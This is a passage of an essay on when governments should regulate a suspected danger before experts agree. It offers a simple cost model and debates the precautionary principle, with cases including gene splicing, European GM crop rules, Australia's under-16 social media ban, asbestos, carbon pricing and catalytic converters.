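A simple model shows when a government should act on a suspected danger and when it should wait. All the numbers in it are invented. The model uses these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *H* is the total harm if it is real and nobody acts.
- *r* is the share of that harm that becomes irreversible while the government waits for proof.
- *e* is the share of harm that the rule prevents.
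- *C* is the cost of the rule.
- *k* is the share of that cost that nobody can recover if the danger turns out to be unreal.

The government can adopt the rule now, or wait for research and adopt it only if the danger proves real. The total losses are:

| | Danger is real | Danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | C + (1 − e)H | kC |
| Wait | C + rH + (1 − e)(1 − r)H | 0 |

If the danger is real, the government pays *C* either way. The extra loss from waiting is rH + (1 − e)(1 − r)H − (1 − e)H, which simplifies to r·e·H. This is the harm that the rule would have prevented during the wait. If the danger is unreal, the extra loss from acting is kC. So acting now is better when

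p·r·e·H > (1 − p)·k·C

or, rearranged,

C < p·r·e·H / (k(1 − p))

Suppose the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and would cause 1,000 units of harm, 30 percent of it during the wait.

| Share of harm prevented (e) | Share of cost lost for good (k) | Highest cost worth paying now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 |

A rule that the government can cheaply undo can therefore cost four times as much as one whose cost can't be recovered and still be worth adopting. A rule that prevents only half the harm is worth half as much as one that prevents all of it.

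The same formula gives a standard of proof. For a fully effective rule that costs 100, the danger has to be at least 25 percent likely if none of the money is recoverable, but only about 8 percent likely if three-quarters of it is. This is close to Wright's point about probability and severity, with the cost of the rule added. As with the window sealant, the level of expert agreement that justifies action depends on how bad it would be to regulate needlessly and how bad it would be to leave a real danger unregulated.

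The model assumes that waiting will show whether the danger is real, and that the government would then adopt the rule if it is. Neither was true of leaded petrol after 1926. If nobody does the research, the choice is between acting now and never acting. The government would also never learn that a rule was unnecessary, so the rule's whole cost would be lost. Acting is then better whenever *C* is below p·e·H, which raises the threshold in the first example from 33 to 100. This suggests that governments should be quicker to act when the only people studying a danger are those who profit from the product.

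### Two kinds of irreversibility

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision whether to build on a wilderness when building would destroy it permanently. They showed that if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value because it keeps the choice open, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

The European Environment Agency applies similar reasoning to regulation. If a warning turns out to be false, the government can cancel the rule, and people have lost only some years of the technology's benefits. If the warning turns out to be true and nobody acted, some of the damage is permanent. Lead is a good example, since it permanently harms children's brains and stays in the soil. But rules can do permanent damage too. Cancelling a rule doesn't bring back patients who died waiting for a drug or recover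 money spent converting factories. In the model, *r* stands for the irreversibility of the technology's damage and *k* for the irreversibility of the rule's damage, and either can be larger.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution today. They modelled a society that consumes a product whose effects build up and may prove harmful. Better information later will let people adjust, which is a reason to worry less now. But people who have consumed less will be better off if the news is bad, which is a reason for more caution. In a standard version of the model, the second effect is stronger only if people's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambles, is below 1. Many estimates are higher. The simple model above leaves out risk aversion because it counts only average losses.

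### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection. It grew out of German air pollution policy in the 1970s. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which 178 countries signed, says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full certainty should not delay cost-effective measures. The American delegation insisted on the word "cost-effective".

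This is a weak form of the principle, because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action. A strong form would ban or strictly control anything that might be harmful until someone proves it safe. Henderson asked for roughly this in 1925.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Regulation also has risks, as Germany's switch from nuclear power to coal showed. If a government must not allow any risk it cannot rule out, it cannot approve a new drug, because the drug may have side effects, or refuse it, because patients may die without it.

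MTBE, an additive that refiners used to replace lead in petrol, is another example of a harmful substitute. It also reduced smog, but McGarity describes in *MTBE* how it leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the US. Congress had foreseen part of the problem and required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the replacement's emissions would not be equally dangerous. But a test of emissions would have missed MTBE's leaks. Judges can also demand so much analysis of substitutes that regulation stalls, as happened to the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991.

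Percival replies that Sunstein and other critics are attacking a strong form of the precautionary principle that regulators have not adopted as a general rule. The critics mostly accept the Rio version, and Sunstein calls the weak form important. Percival adds that critics count the harmful side effects of regulation but not the beneficial ones. For example, limits on carbon monoxide from cars also reduced deaths from accidents and suicides. Sunstein accepts that something like the principle makes sense for possible catastrophes whose costs and benefits nobody can estimate.

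Sunstein is right that the strong form of the precautionary principle fails as a rule for everything, but it can work for one class of product. American drug law has put the burden of proof on manufacturers for decades without paralysing anyone, because the regulator never has to prove that refusing a drug is harmless. Patients keep the older medicines while they wait. This avoids the contradiction, but delaying drugs can still harm patients, as the drugs missing from American pharmacies in the 1970s showed. Henderson's demand looks wise in hindsight because lead was very harmful and engines could have run on something else.

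Adopting the precautionary principle does not seem to have made Europe generally stricter. A comparison of 100 risks led by Jonathan Wiener found that Europe and the US were about equally precautionary over four decades. The political scientist David Vogel disagrees and thinks Europe has become stricter than the US since about 1990. Percival points out that the principle does not specify how strict rules should be, so neither finding is a good test of it.

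But if the weak form does not specify how likely a danger must be or how much to spend on preventing it, it gives a regulator little help with a hard case. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in 2000. Its guidelines call for a scientific evaluation first, then measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection, after weighing the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Under the guidelines, officials should review these measures as new evidence arrives and be able to assign responsibility for producing it. In 1926 the American committee asked for more research on leaded petrol, but Congress never assigned or funded independent researchers to do it.

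## Rules adopted while experts disagreed

In 1976 the US government restricted gene splicing on evidence about as thin as that against leaded petrol in 1926. This time it paid for the follow-up research, and it relaxed the rules as the results came in. The European Union (EU) also regulated genetically modified crops while experts disagreed, but it kept its rules strict after most of the evidence proved reassuring. Australia set a minimum age for social media during a dispute among researchers that continues today.

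### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker and then spread, and Berg cancelled the experiment. Morone and Woodhouse write that the worry grew until July 1974, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to put off the riskiest experiments, which they did voluntarily.

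In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nobody there could say how likely an accident was. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 appeal for a pause but now wanted to end it. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that provisional guidelines would become law, while the activist group Science for the People objected that biologists should not be regulating their own work. With only a few votes against, the participants agreed to a compromise in which the riskiest experiments would stay on hold and the rest could go ahead under safeguards that matched the suspected danger.

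The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They banned six types of experiment, such as releasing altered organisms outdoors or giving drug resistance to germs that cause disease. For everything else they required two kinds of containment:

- **Physical containment** kept organisms in the laboratory. The most hazardous permitted work needed air locks, shower rooms and equipment to decontaminate the air.
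- **Biological containment** meant using bacteria too feeble to survive if they got out. The usual choice was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

A university that broke the guidelines risked losing its grants.

The public argument started just as the scientists were reaching agreement. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, supported by the Nobel laureate George Wald, fought Harvard's plans for a gene-splicing laboratory. In 1977 members of Congress proposed 16 bills on gene splicing, none of which reached the floor. The leading Senate bill would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories.

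By then researchers were testing the main fears directly. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. Over two years, other researchers repeatedly tested the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 and never found it. The NIH also paid researchers to try to make something dangerous by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself. Critics pointed out that this combination was still a new way to catch the disease. Taking antibiotics can also make people easier for some strains to colonise.

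Most specialists found the results reassuring, and thousands of experiments had caused no known illness. The NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by the spring of 1982 they no longer banned any category of experiment.

The restrictions do not seem to have hindered research much. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work at Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, because the rules required strict containment. Genentech avoided this requirement by building the gene from chemicals, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale within a few years.

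Some critics thought the scientists had united out of self-interest once Congress threatened to regulate them. The NIH also both funded and policed the research, so applicants had a reason not to annoy it. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part but doubt that it explains the agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet experts went on arguing about nuclear power for decades. A biologist could also have made a career by proving the majority wrong. This reply is fairly convincing because the critics could examine the experiments for themselves.

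Gene splicing may be a weak counterexample to premise 1. Experts disagreed about its risk in 1976, but if the danger was as small as the tests suggest, the guidelines prevented little harm and so were not very effective. Ozone and leaded petrol are better evidence that governments can reduce harm without agreement on its size. Gene splicing does count against the advice to hold back. The guidelines guarded against a possible danger while imposing little burden, and most of that burden ended when the NIH relaxed them. Under the timing model, that is a good reason to act early.

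### Modified crops in Europe

The first large shipments of genetically modified American soya reached Europe in the autumn of 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that BSE had probably spread to people, which made it harder for Europeans to trust official assurances about food.

Scientists disagreed about the crops. Besides the spread of the new genes, some worried about allergies to the new proteins. In 1999 a laboratory study at Cornell University found that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Field studies published two years later found that caterpillars were rarely exposed to enough of the pollen to harm them.

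The EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004, and it tightened its law during that time. Since 2001 a company has had to submit a risk assessment for each crop and monitor it after approval, and each approval lasts at most ten years. Foods with modified ingredients need a label. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of crops it had approved, and more than half did. For two decades the only modified crop European farmers grew on any scale was one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But their livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

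The evidence became much clearer over this period. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects that the EU had funded over 25 years, and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were worse for human health. They did find that weeds had become resistant to the herbicides used with some of these crops, a serious problem for farmers. About 300 people had signed a statement in 2015 denying that there was any scientific consensus on safety, but no body as authoritative as the Commission or the Academies took that side.

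These findings concern crops that had already passed tests, so they do not show that testing was pointless. In the 1990s an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soya to make it more nutritious. Tests showed that people allergic to the nuts would react to the soya as well, and the company dropped it. This case is a good reason to check each new protein before sale, though it does little to justify blocking a crop that has passed.

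It is hard to say how much Europe lost by restricting genetically modified crops. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that these crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poorer countries, where insects do more damage, so European farmers would probably have gained less.

The EU has now relaxed its rules for some newer techniques. Gene editing can change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot without adding genes from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court had ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 law. That law exempts older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in a plant's DNA, so a breeder could face more regulation for making a single chosen change than for causing many random mutations.

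The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) puts edited plants into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding | Those with more complex changes |
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
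| Labels | On seed, but not on food | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing them | Not allowed | Allowed |

Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* explains the rules on labels and national bans. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example of what breeders might make with these techniques.

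One reason for the change was that the rules were hard to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they cannot tell some edited plants from natural mutants, so inspectors had no test for some of the plants they were supposed to control.

According to the European Commission, the new rules took effect in July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. They leave crops with genes from other species under the old law. The regulation's preamble justifies this on the grounds that such plants "might bear specific risks associated to the transgene" (the added gene) and that there is no sign that the old requirements need adapting. The Brazil nut case supports the first reason, but the second is hard to reconcile with what the Commission itself concluded in 2010.

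### Australia's minimum age for social media

In November 2024 Australia's parliament barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children off, and it does not punish children or their parents. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) lists ten platforms the law covers, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, and puts the maximum fine at A$49.5 million.

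Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that it helped cause a sharp rise in teenage depression and anxiety in the early 2010s. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replies that most studies find small or mixed links, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media harms the health of adolescents as a whole, though it accepted that some are harmed. In October 2024 more than 140 academics and children's organisations argued in a letter that an age ban was too blunt.

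Newer research has not settled the argument. In *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, Gilbert (2026) reports findings that favour a later start but also suggest that parents and schools may matter as much as restricting access.

So far the law has changed children's behaviour very little. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents before the law took effect and again three months after. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake accounts or borrowed a friend's or relative's account. About two-thirds of the group had encountered an age check, but often they only had to state their age.

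The online safety regulator, eSafety, found a somewhat larger effect on accounts. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 percent around the time the law took effect to 42.1 percent the following Australian autumn. But 81.5 percent had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Some of that use is legal, because the law bars accounts and people can watch YouTube without one.

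In a smaller study released in December 2026, 57 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had lost a social media account, but 105 had kept or opened at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). The 136 teenagers spent about as much time on social media each day as a similar group had in 2024.

These comparisons could understate the law's effect if teenagers' social media use would have risen without it. The Newcastle study provides weak evidence of this, since daily use rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover, while it stayed level at ages 12 and 13 and fell slightly at 14 and 15. But habits change quickly in the teenage years, so older teenagers' use is an imperfect guide to what younger ones would have done without the law.

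The government has responded by trying to strengthen enforcement. In June 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that too many children were still on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid (South China Morning Post, *Australia PM*, 2026). A bill that month proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). In October, The News International (2026) reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* that the communications minister had said the government would take five platforms to court. Reddit and a rights group have asked the High Court to strike down the law.

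CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government accuses the platforms of complying slowly to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. The platforms do have a motive, because Britain, France, Spain and several others are preparing such laws. But checking ages is also difficult when teenagers are determined to get round the checks.

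Australia's experience therefore provides little evidence yet about whether regulation can work without expert agreement on the risk. If teenagers' mental health does not improve, the reason could be that social media was not doing much harm or that most of them kept using it.

### Five strategies for acting early

Morone and Woodhouse studied how the US regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing and threats to the ozone layer, and how it was approaching global warming. They found five sensible strategies where they had expected bungling, though regulators rarely used all of them or used them fully.

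| Strategy | In gene splicing | In another case |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against the potential hazard | Sealed laboratories and enfeebled bacteria | Containment buildings around reactors |
| Proceed cautiously | Strict limits before anyone had shown harm | The American ban on CFC sprays |
| Test the risks | Volunteers swallowed K-12 | In 1985 engineers deliberately cut off coolant to a small reactor in Idaho |
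| Set priorities | Researchers first studied the worst scenarios and the most common bacterium | A committee picks a few chemicals each year for testing, out of more than 60,000 |
| Learn from experience | The NIH relaxed the rules as safe experiments accumulated | New training for reactor operators after Three Mile Island |

The strategies depend on one another. Regulators normally learn by trial and error, but this is too dangerous when a single error might start an epidemic. Early precautions make errors survivable, so that people can learn from them. Regulators then test and monitor, and tighten or loosen those precautions according to what they find. Experts don't need to agree on the risk at the start, as long as someone finds out how large it is.

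Morone and Woodhouse noticed that no technology in their study had caused a catastrophe in the US, and asked whether these strategies were the reason. They conceded that the country had partly been lucky, and that some of the consequences had yet to appear. Their view of the record was also generous, because they were interested in threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and asbestos was already killing that many in the US when they wrote.

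As with American reactors, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each experiment has a chance *p* of causing an accident, the chance of no accidents in *n* experiments is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/n. So after 5,000 experiments without an accident, we still cannot confidently rule out a risk of 3 in 5,000. At that risk, the next 5,000 experiments would cause three accidents on average, which might be acceptable if each were an ordinary laboratory injury but would be terrible if each started an epidemic.

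The tests make luck an unlikely explanation for the good outcome with gene splicing. They showed that K-12 dies in the gut and that an added gene seldom makes it dangerous, so an accident would probably do no harm. But they also strengthen the other objection, that the danger was small all along and the precautions had little to do with the outcome. Morone and Woodhouse can reply that nobody knew this in 1975, and that it is sensible to insure a house even if it never burns down. This defends the decision, but it doesn't show that the strategies prevent disasters. To show that, they would need examples of similar dangers that regulators handled without the strategies. Leaded petrol is a rough example, since for decades officials neither limited the damage nor tested for it, and the damage was severe. But it is only one case, and it is easy to pick in hindsight.

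### Why some rules harden

The American guidelines on gene splicing loosened within six years, while the rules on nuclear power mostly got tighter. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this to differences between the hazards. Biologists could contain an accident and test the risks they feared in a laboratory. Nobody could be sure of containing a large meltdown or test one at full scale, so estimates of the risk stayed hypothetical and the argument continued.

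Researchers tested genetically modified crops for decades, but Europe's rules stayed strict, so the ability to test a technology can't fully explain why rules loosen. One difference is who had the power to change the rules. The NIH could revise its own guidelines after consulting a committee. In the EU, the Commission had to propose a new law, and the Parliament and a large majority of governments had to accept it. Lederberg was right to worry about guidelines turning into legislation. If Congress had created a national commission in 1977, loosening the rules would probably have taken much longer.

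The way a rule is written also affects how easily regulators can adjust it to new evidence. The 1976 guidelines sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be, so the NIH could move an experiment to a lower grade when new results came in. The European law applied to a plant because of how it was made, and safety data could not change that. The Delaney Clause, an American law of 1958, was similarly inflexible. It banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they found questionable chemicals in almost every food, and regulators rarely applied the clause because it had become unrealistic. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from it until 1996.

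Who wants the change also matters. The biologists the NIH regulated also advised it, and they wanted to get on with their work. European shoppers had little to gain from maize that mainly helps farmers, while organic growers and environmental groups had reasons to defend the rules. Many opponents also objected to seed patents and the power of large companies, and safety studies could not resolve those objections.

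Rules that are easy to relax are risky because the people who want them relaxed often profit from the change. The NIH was lucky that the evidence supported the relaxation its advisers stood to gain from. The evidence on leaded petrol went against the industry's interests, and industry research kept the limits loose for decades. A provisional rule therefore needs a review date and researchers whose funding does not depend on what they find. Reviewers must be able to tighten the rule, as the members of the ozone treaty did, as well as loosen it.

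Australia's law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. The reviewers will have plenty of evidence about how children get round age checks but, unless compliance improves, much less about what happens to children who stay off social media.

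## Agreement on the remedy

Experts can agree that something is dangerous without knowing what to do about it. After specialists agreed that cigarettes cause cancer, many smokers switched to filtered and low-tar brands to reduce the risk. These cigarettes gave off less tar in testing machines, but people who switched tended to inhale more deeply or smoke more, and later research found little or no benefit to their health.

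Agreement on the remedy, which premise 2 requires, covers three separate questions:

1. Does a technique exist?
2. Does it reduce the harm in ordinary use, as well as in a test?
3. Is it worth its cost, including any harm from whatever replaces the old product?

Engineers can usually tell whether a remedy is available and affordable. Finding out whether it works takes measurements of what happens to people. Cigarette filters, for example, were available and cheap, but they didn't work. Whether to require a remedy depends partly on values.

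### Asbestos, an accepted danger

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat, so manufacturers put it in insulation, cement pipes and brakes. People who breathe the dust can develop lung cancer, scarred lungs or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs), often decades later. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) dates the scientific consensus on these dangers to the 1960s and cites a low estimate of 300,000 American deaths over the twentieth century.

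The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk", and the agency chose asbestos as its test case. It announced its plans in 1979. *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) recounts that White House budget officials objected in 1984, and the EPA gave up and referred the matter to two other agencies. It changed its mind after its own staff protested in public and members of Congress criticised it. In July 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages over seven years.

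A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban in October 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the law required the EPA to protect people adequately by the "least burdensome" means, and they held that the agency had not shown that a ban met this test. It had compared a ban with having no further regulation, and never worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

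The EPA had also refused to assess the dangers of substitutes. Factories make plastic pipe from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. Engineers whom the agency itself had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe on cars designed for asbestos ones. And the EPA had counted only the lives saved before 2000, then used the uncounted later ones to justify very high costs. The court picked out several products from the agency's own figures:

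| Product banned | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

These products made the rule look worse than it was. The EPA expected the whole ban to save 148 lives, after discounting future ones, for $450–800 million, or about $3–5.4 million per life. Brakes and similar products accounted for more than 100 of those lives. The court even said that banning asbestos brakes on new cars "appears reasonable", since most carmakers had already switched. If the EPA had started with new cars and estimated the cost of the milder options, it might well have won.

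Many people concluded from the ruling that the law's cost test made it impossible to ban anything. Rothschild, who searched the EPA's archives, argues instead that the agency could have justified the ban if it had put figures on benefits it already had the information to estimate. The argument is persuasive about the benefits, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 would still have been at risk more than 30 years after the EPA stopped counting. But a better count of lives would not have shown whether a cheaper rule could save most of them. McGarity predicted that the duty to analyse every milder option would discourage the EPA from trying again. The agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under this law until after Congress amended it in 2016.

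The amendment removed the words "least burdensome" and barred the EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In return, the chemical industry got tighter limits on what states could regulate.

By then, American industry had almost stopped using asbestos. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary, that consumption of raw fibre fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 50 tonnes in 2025, and attributes the fall to health and liability concerns. Workers had been suing manufacturers successfully since 1973. Workplace rules also got stricter, although in 1986 the workplace safety agency conceded that workers still faced a significant risk at the lowest dust level most employers could achieve. Lawsuits and workplace limits therefore achieved much of what the ban was meant to, but people kept breathing the dust in the meantime.

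The EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) finally banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The main users were eight plants that make chlorine. Converting them would cost $2.8–3.4 billion, but the EPA expected their owners to convert eventually without a rule. It therefore estimated that the net effect on these plants, at a 3 percent discount rate, would be between a cost of $7 million a year and a saving of $1 million a year. It valued preventing the cancers it could quantify at only about $6,000 a year, because so few people were still exposed. The ban had other benefits, such as less pollution from power stations, but it would probably have failed under the law's 1976 wording. The last chlorine plants have until 2036 to convert, and one use of gaskets in nuclear waste disposal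 can continue until 2037. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

The asbestos ban is still in force. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the EPA considered rewriting it in 2025 but dropped the idea that July. Chemical companies' associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, as did a union and several health groups that thought it was too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all these challenges on 19 November 2026 in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members.

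The court did not decide whether the EPA had justified the ban. Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that in September 2026 other judges of the same court had thrown out a rule, issued under the same amended law, that prohibited 40 of 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride. They also threw out the agency's finding of risk, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. So courts can still overturn such bans under the amended law.

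### Climate change and the price of carbon

Experts agree more about climate change than they did about banning asbestos, yet governments have done far less than the experts recommend. Climate scientists broadly agree on the danger. Most economists favour charging for each tonne of carbon dioxide, because people and companies then cut emissions wherever it is cheapest. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including over two dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for a carbon tax, but Congress has never passed one. The World Bank calculated in 2025 that carbon taxes and trading schemes covered about 28 percent of the world's emissions, often at low prices.

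The politics of the tax are harder than its enforcement. A government can collect the tax from the companies that extract or import fuel, but voters would see the cost in their fuel bills at once, while the benefits would be spread over the whole world and many decades.

Economists also agree more on whether to tax carbon than on how high the tax should be. The EPA valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $1 to $7 during President Trump's first term and at $190 in 2023. Much of the gap comes from different choices about whether to count damage in other countries and how much weight to give future people. Those are questions of value, which neither climate scientists nor economists can settle with evidence.

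In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, using the standard of proof Congress had adopted in 1977 after the leaded petrol case. The finding became the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. In September 2025 the US National Academies said the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. The EPA still repealed the finding in February 2026, mainly on the grounds that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over global warming. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) ranked the repeal among the five most important. States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

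Climate policy is therefore good evidence that expert agreement is not enough to produce strong rules, or to protect them once they exist. It is not evidence either way on whether agreement is necessary. To test that, we need a case where a government acted before anyone had a remedy.

### Making carmakers find a remedy

A technology-forcing rule sets a target that existing technology cannot meet, so that firms must develop something new. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, a year later. Congress based the figure on how clean it thought the air should be, and no carmaker could meet it at the time. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the law could stop car production altogether.

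Congress had reason to distrust such warnings. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. But independent experts were doubtful too. In January 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the necessary technology was not yet available.

The solution was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system. Hot gases pass through a ceramic honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum, which make carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Later versions also break down nitrogen oxides. The engineer Eugène Houdry had patented a converter in the 1950s, but leaded petrol ruined it. Carmakers and their suppliers still had to make one that was cheap, small and durable, and the EPA had to ensure that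 service stations sold unleaded petrol.

The companies asked for more time. The EPA refused in 1972, but an appeals court told it to reconsider. The judges reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay might shut down car factories, while wrongly granting one would do little damage because most cars on the road would be old ones. The EPA then allowed an extra year, the first of several delays, but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models had converters.

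| Pollutant | Original deadline for the 90 percent cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unburnt fuel | 1975 models | The full standard applied from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 models | The full standard applied from 1981, with exemptions for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 models | Congress relaxed the cut to about 75 percent from 1981; the original level came in from 1994 |

Some drivers undermined the rule by filling new cars with leaded petrol, which was cheaper. McGarity describes how they used funnels or broke the narrow filler neck that was supposed to stop them.

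The rule still worked very well. The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Carbon monoxide from road vehicles has fallen by about 90 percent, even though Americans drive nearly three times as far as they did in 1970. Later, stricter standards account for part of this.

Europe gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the American law. The European Community did not effectively require catalytic converters on all new petrol cars until 1993, and most European cars had none until the late 1980s. Volkswagen was already fitting them to the cars it sold in America. We should expect carmakers to leave converters out when the law doesn't require them, because the buyer pays for the converter while most of the benefit goes to other people.

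The catalytic converter is a clear counterexample to premise 2, because the government regulated the danger well even though experts had not agreed beforehand on a measure that would work at an acceptable cost. The chemistry was already known and only the engineering was missing, which is one reason the gamble was reasonable. But knowing the chemistry is a much weaker condition than premise 2, since a legislator who insisted on an agreed remedy in 1970 would have voted against the law.

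A smaller case involved mirex, a pesticide that the US government sprayed from bombers over the South to kill fire ants. It caused cancer in laboratory mice, and an EPA survey found it in the body fat of many people in the region. In the 1970s the only registered alternative was chlordane, which the EPA was also considering banning. Officials feared that without mirex the ants would spread unchecked. Environmental lawyers replied that nobody would develop an alternative while the government was giving mirex away. The parties agreed to phase it out over two years, and four companies applied to register substitutes in that time. Fifteen years later the ants were still a nuisance but had barely extended their range.

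The EPA was more cautious about chlordane and let people keep using it against termites because its staff doubted that the industry could quickly find a replacement. Thousands of people were exposed as a result. McGarity considers that exemption a mistake.

### Techniques, results and plans

Forcing prescribes a result and leaves the technique to the firm, but there are other ways to write a rule. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared the options in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They observed that a firm plans, acts and then produces a result, such as clean or dirty air. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages.

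| The rule prescribes | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| A technique | Every boiler must have a safety valve | The regulator knows what works, and firms are similar enough to use the same method |
| A result | A car may emit at most 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile | The regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost |
| A management process | A meat plant must work out where germs could get in, and control those points | Firms differ a lot, and the result is hard to measure |

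Rules about results are usually attractive when results are easy to measure, because each firm can look for its own cheapest method. But a regulator cannot test every hamburger for bacteria, or wait for explosions to judge whether a chemical plant is safe. If plants also differ greatly, no single technique will suit them all. In this situation, Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules, which require firms to write, follow and document their own safety plans.

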